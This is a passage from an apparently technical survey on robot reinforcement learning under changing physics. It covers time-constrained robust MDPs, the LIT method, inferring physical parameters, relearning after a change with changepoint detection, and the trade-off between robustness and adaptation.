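One way to soften the trade-off is to rule out the rectangular adversary's sudden changes in physics. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues limit how fast the adversary can change the physics. If ψ stands for the physical parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the adversary must satisfy

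‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

L was 0.001 in training, so the adversary needed 1,000 steps, a full Hopper episode, to move friction from one end of its range to the other. With L = 0, the physics would stay fixed for the whole episode, as in a perturbation sweep.

The limit makes the present parameters part of the problem, because they determine what the adversary can do next. The value function therefore depends on ψ as well as on the state, and the robust backup becomes

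V(s, ψ) ← max over a of ( min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of E( r + γV(s′, ψ + b) ) )

where b is the adversary's change to the parameters. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeating this backup converges, provided the agent observes ψ. A real robot usually does not. They therefore tested three kinds of agent: one that observes ψ, one that observes the previous state and action as a clue to ψ, and one that observes only the current state. They added the limit to M2TD3 and RARL and trained on the three-parameter ranges of the RRLS benchmark. The table uses the same normalized score, averaged over five robots.

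| Method | Worst case, slowly changing physics | Worst case, fixed physics | Average, fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with the limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with the limit, observing ψ | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The first column favors the agents that trained with the limit, because the test adversary had the same L. The other two columns avoid this bias and show the main result. The agent trained against the slow adversary without observing ψ matched M2TD3's worst-case score. It also had a higher average score than domain randomization, while M2TD3 did not. On Hopper, its average score corresponds to a return of about 2,760, compared with 1,690 for domain randomization and 1,190 for M2TD3. Its worst-case return on Hopper was only about 330, so the robot fell early in its worst cell.

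The gain varied across robots. On Ant, where M2TD3's worst-case advantage is clearest, the agent with the slow adversary did no better than TD3 in the worst case. The tables show that the limit reduces the conflict between average and worst-case returns, but they omit nominal returns, so they don't show whether it also reduces the loss in nominal return. The method needs a simulator whose physics the adversary can set, whereas RMBPO's adversary changes predictions and has no physical parameters whose changes could be slowed.

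### Showing the policy what the nominal robot would do

Another way to soften the trade-off is to keep an expert on the nominal robot and let the randomized policy consult it. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, built this method, called LIT, for a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. It has two stages:

1. In a simulator with fixed physics, they train an ideal policy and a dynamics model that predicts the next observation, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
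2. In a simulator with randomized physics, they train the final policy. Besides its usual observations, it receives the action that the ideal policy would take and the next observation that the dynamics model predicts.

The final policy can ignore this advice, which comes from a model of the wrong physics whenever the robot is heavier or the floor more slippery. LIT also multiplies μ by a weight that falls toward zero as σ rises, so unreliable predictions have less influence. This weighting is based on the finding that σ rose along with the actual prediction error when something pushed the robot in a way the model had never seen. Adding the ideal action directly to the policy's output, which applies the same advice more forcefully, sped up early training and then made it collapse.

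In 1,000 simulated trials per terrain, LIT cut the error in forward and sideways speed from 0.170 to 0.120 on smooth slopes, from 0.387 to 0.162 on rough slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs. Turning error on stairs rose slightly, from 0.515 to 0.552. The paper also reports a sixteenfold improvement on scattered obstacles, but both of LIT's numbers there match its numbers for smooth slopes exactly, so they may be a copying error.

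LIT was more robust as well as more accurate. Training included pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to 1 meter per second. In a test with pushes of up to 3 meters per second, LIT stayed upright in over 300 more of 2,000 trials than the same method without the advice. It also handled heavy loads on stairs better, although it had trained with loads of at most 2 kilograms.

The baseline is a randomized policy, so these results show that LIT does better than randomization alone. They do not show how much performance LIT still loses under nominal physics, which would require comparing it with the ideal policy under fixed physics. LIT also needs an extra stage of training for its advice.

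### Inferring the physics from recent experience

Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute their randomized car's caution to its policy having no memory. The policy cannot work out which friction it is driving on, so it has to choose a speed that is safe on all of them. If that is right, a policy that can infer the physics should lose less return. Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method of this kind described by He and Xu, trains in randomized simulators, where a small network learns to summarize the physics from the robot's recent movements. On a real Unitree A1 robot, it adapted within a fraction of a second without changing the policy's weights.

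Two direct tests give less support to the explanation. Ferede and colleagues gave their drone policy past actions, past states or the true physical parameters as extra inputs, and none of these clearly improved its return. They did not expect this, and suggest training longer or presenting the parameters differently. In the time-constrained experiments, observing ψ raised the average score only from 2.91 to 3.12 and lowered the worst-case score under fixed physics. Part of the caution may therefore come from the difficulty of learning one policy for many kinds of physics, even when the policy can observe the physical parameters.

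Inferring the physics works only for changes that resemble those in training, and it needs an adjustable simulator. An agent that learned from one nominal environment has to learn the new physics after the change.

### Relearning after the change

A model-based agent can keep training after deployment, but its stored data then describes the wrong physics. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, measured how much this matters. A DreamerV3 agent learned to walk for 150,000 frames on Walker Walk. Then either gravity doubled or the motors lost half their strength, and the agent trained for another 90,000 frames in one of three ways:

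- **Continuing** kept all the old data.
- **Resetting the model** kept the data but restarted the part of the world model that predicts dynamics.
- **Discarding data** kept the networks and cut the stored data from about 150,000 transitions to the most recent 10,000, so that new data replaced the old within about 10,000 frames.

| Change | Frames after the change | Continuing | Resetting the model | Discarding data |
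|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept its old data never recovered. After 30,000 new transitions, only about a sixth of its stored data described the new physics, so it was still learning mostly from the old physics. Resetting the model caused a second drop in return while the new model learned from scratch, but the agent then caught up. Discarding the old data avoided the second drop because the network that encodes observations was still useful. Gravity changes how a body moves but not what its sensors measure. An MBPO agent that continued learning after a change would probably have the same problem as the agent that kept its old data, since it refits its model to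 all stored data.

The agent recovered to a return of 459, about half of the roughly 900 it collected before the change. Yang did not train an agent from scratch under doubled gravity, so it is unclear how much of the lost return could have been recovered. The three seeds per condition also share one pretrained agent, which makes the results look more consistent than three independent training runs would.

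Discarding old data is harmful when the change is mild. With gravity at 1.5 times nominal, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900 on its own, while the one that discarded data leveled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid. An agent therefore needs to estimate the size of a change as well as detect it.

To notice it, Yang uses the world model's own prediction error. Every 100 frames, the detector computes z_t, the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its recent average, and updates a running sum:

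S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5 )

The alarm sounds when S_t passes 8. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above normal and stays there, the sum grows by 2.5 per check and passes 8 at the fourth check, after 400 frames. In the experiment with doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three seeds, with no earlier false alarms. The comparisons in the table started each response at the known time of the change, but a run in which the detector triggered the response recovered equally well.

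### When the agent must cope at once

Detecting the change took seconds of simulated time, but recovering took far longer. The best agent averaged 323 points over the first 30,000 frames, which are 30 full episodes or about 12 minutes of walking. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a robot during those minutes. A simulated walker can start again after a fall, but the unrandomized racing drone, which failed on the real track after a handful of gates, would have had to survive many such flights to learn from them.

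The two-gait example gives a way to compare the costs. Suppose the floor has normal friction for N episodes and then becomes slippery for good. The robust agent loses 400 points in each of the N episodes. The ordinary agent loses nothing until the change, then 1,300 points per episode until it has adapted. If adapting takes 30 episodes, it loses 39,000 points in total, which equals the robust agent's loss at

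N = 30 × 1,300 / 400 ≈ 98

By this calculation, adapting is better than robustness only if the floor changes later than that. The calculation leaves out broken parts and injured bystanders, which can make even one fall unacceptable. It also assumes that the change lasts, but a robot may cross a wet patch in two seconds, before any retraining could help.

To adapt outside the simulator, the robot must also be able to measure its reward, or something close to it, and have the computing power to retrain. It has to keep exploring too, because a robot that lies on the floor collects little data about walking.

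An agent could walk with its ordinary policy until the detector signals a change, plan cautiously with the post-hoc planner of Herremans and colleagues while it relearns, and then return to its ordinary policy. The planner would still predict with a model of the old physics, so the radius would have to be large enough to include the change.

Slow wear needs a different response because the detector compares each error with its recent average. A motor that weakens over weeks raises both the error and the average, so it may never trigger the alarm. An agent that keeps learning could follow this drift if it steadily replaced its oldest data. An agent that does not learn after deployment would need to be robust from the start, and time-constrained training prepares it for slow change.
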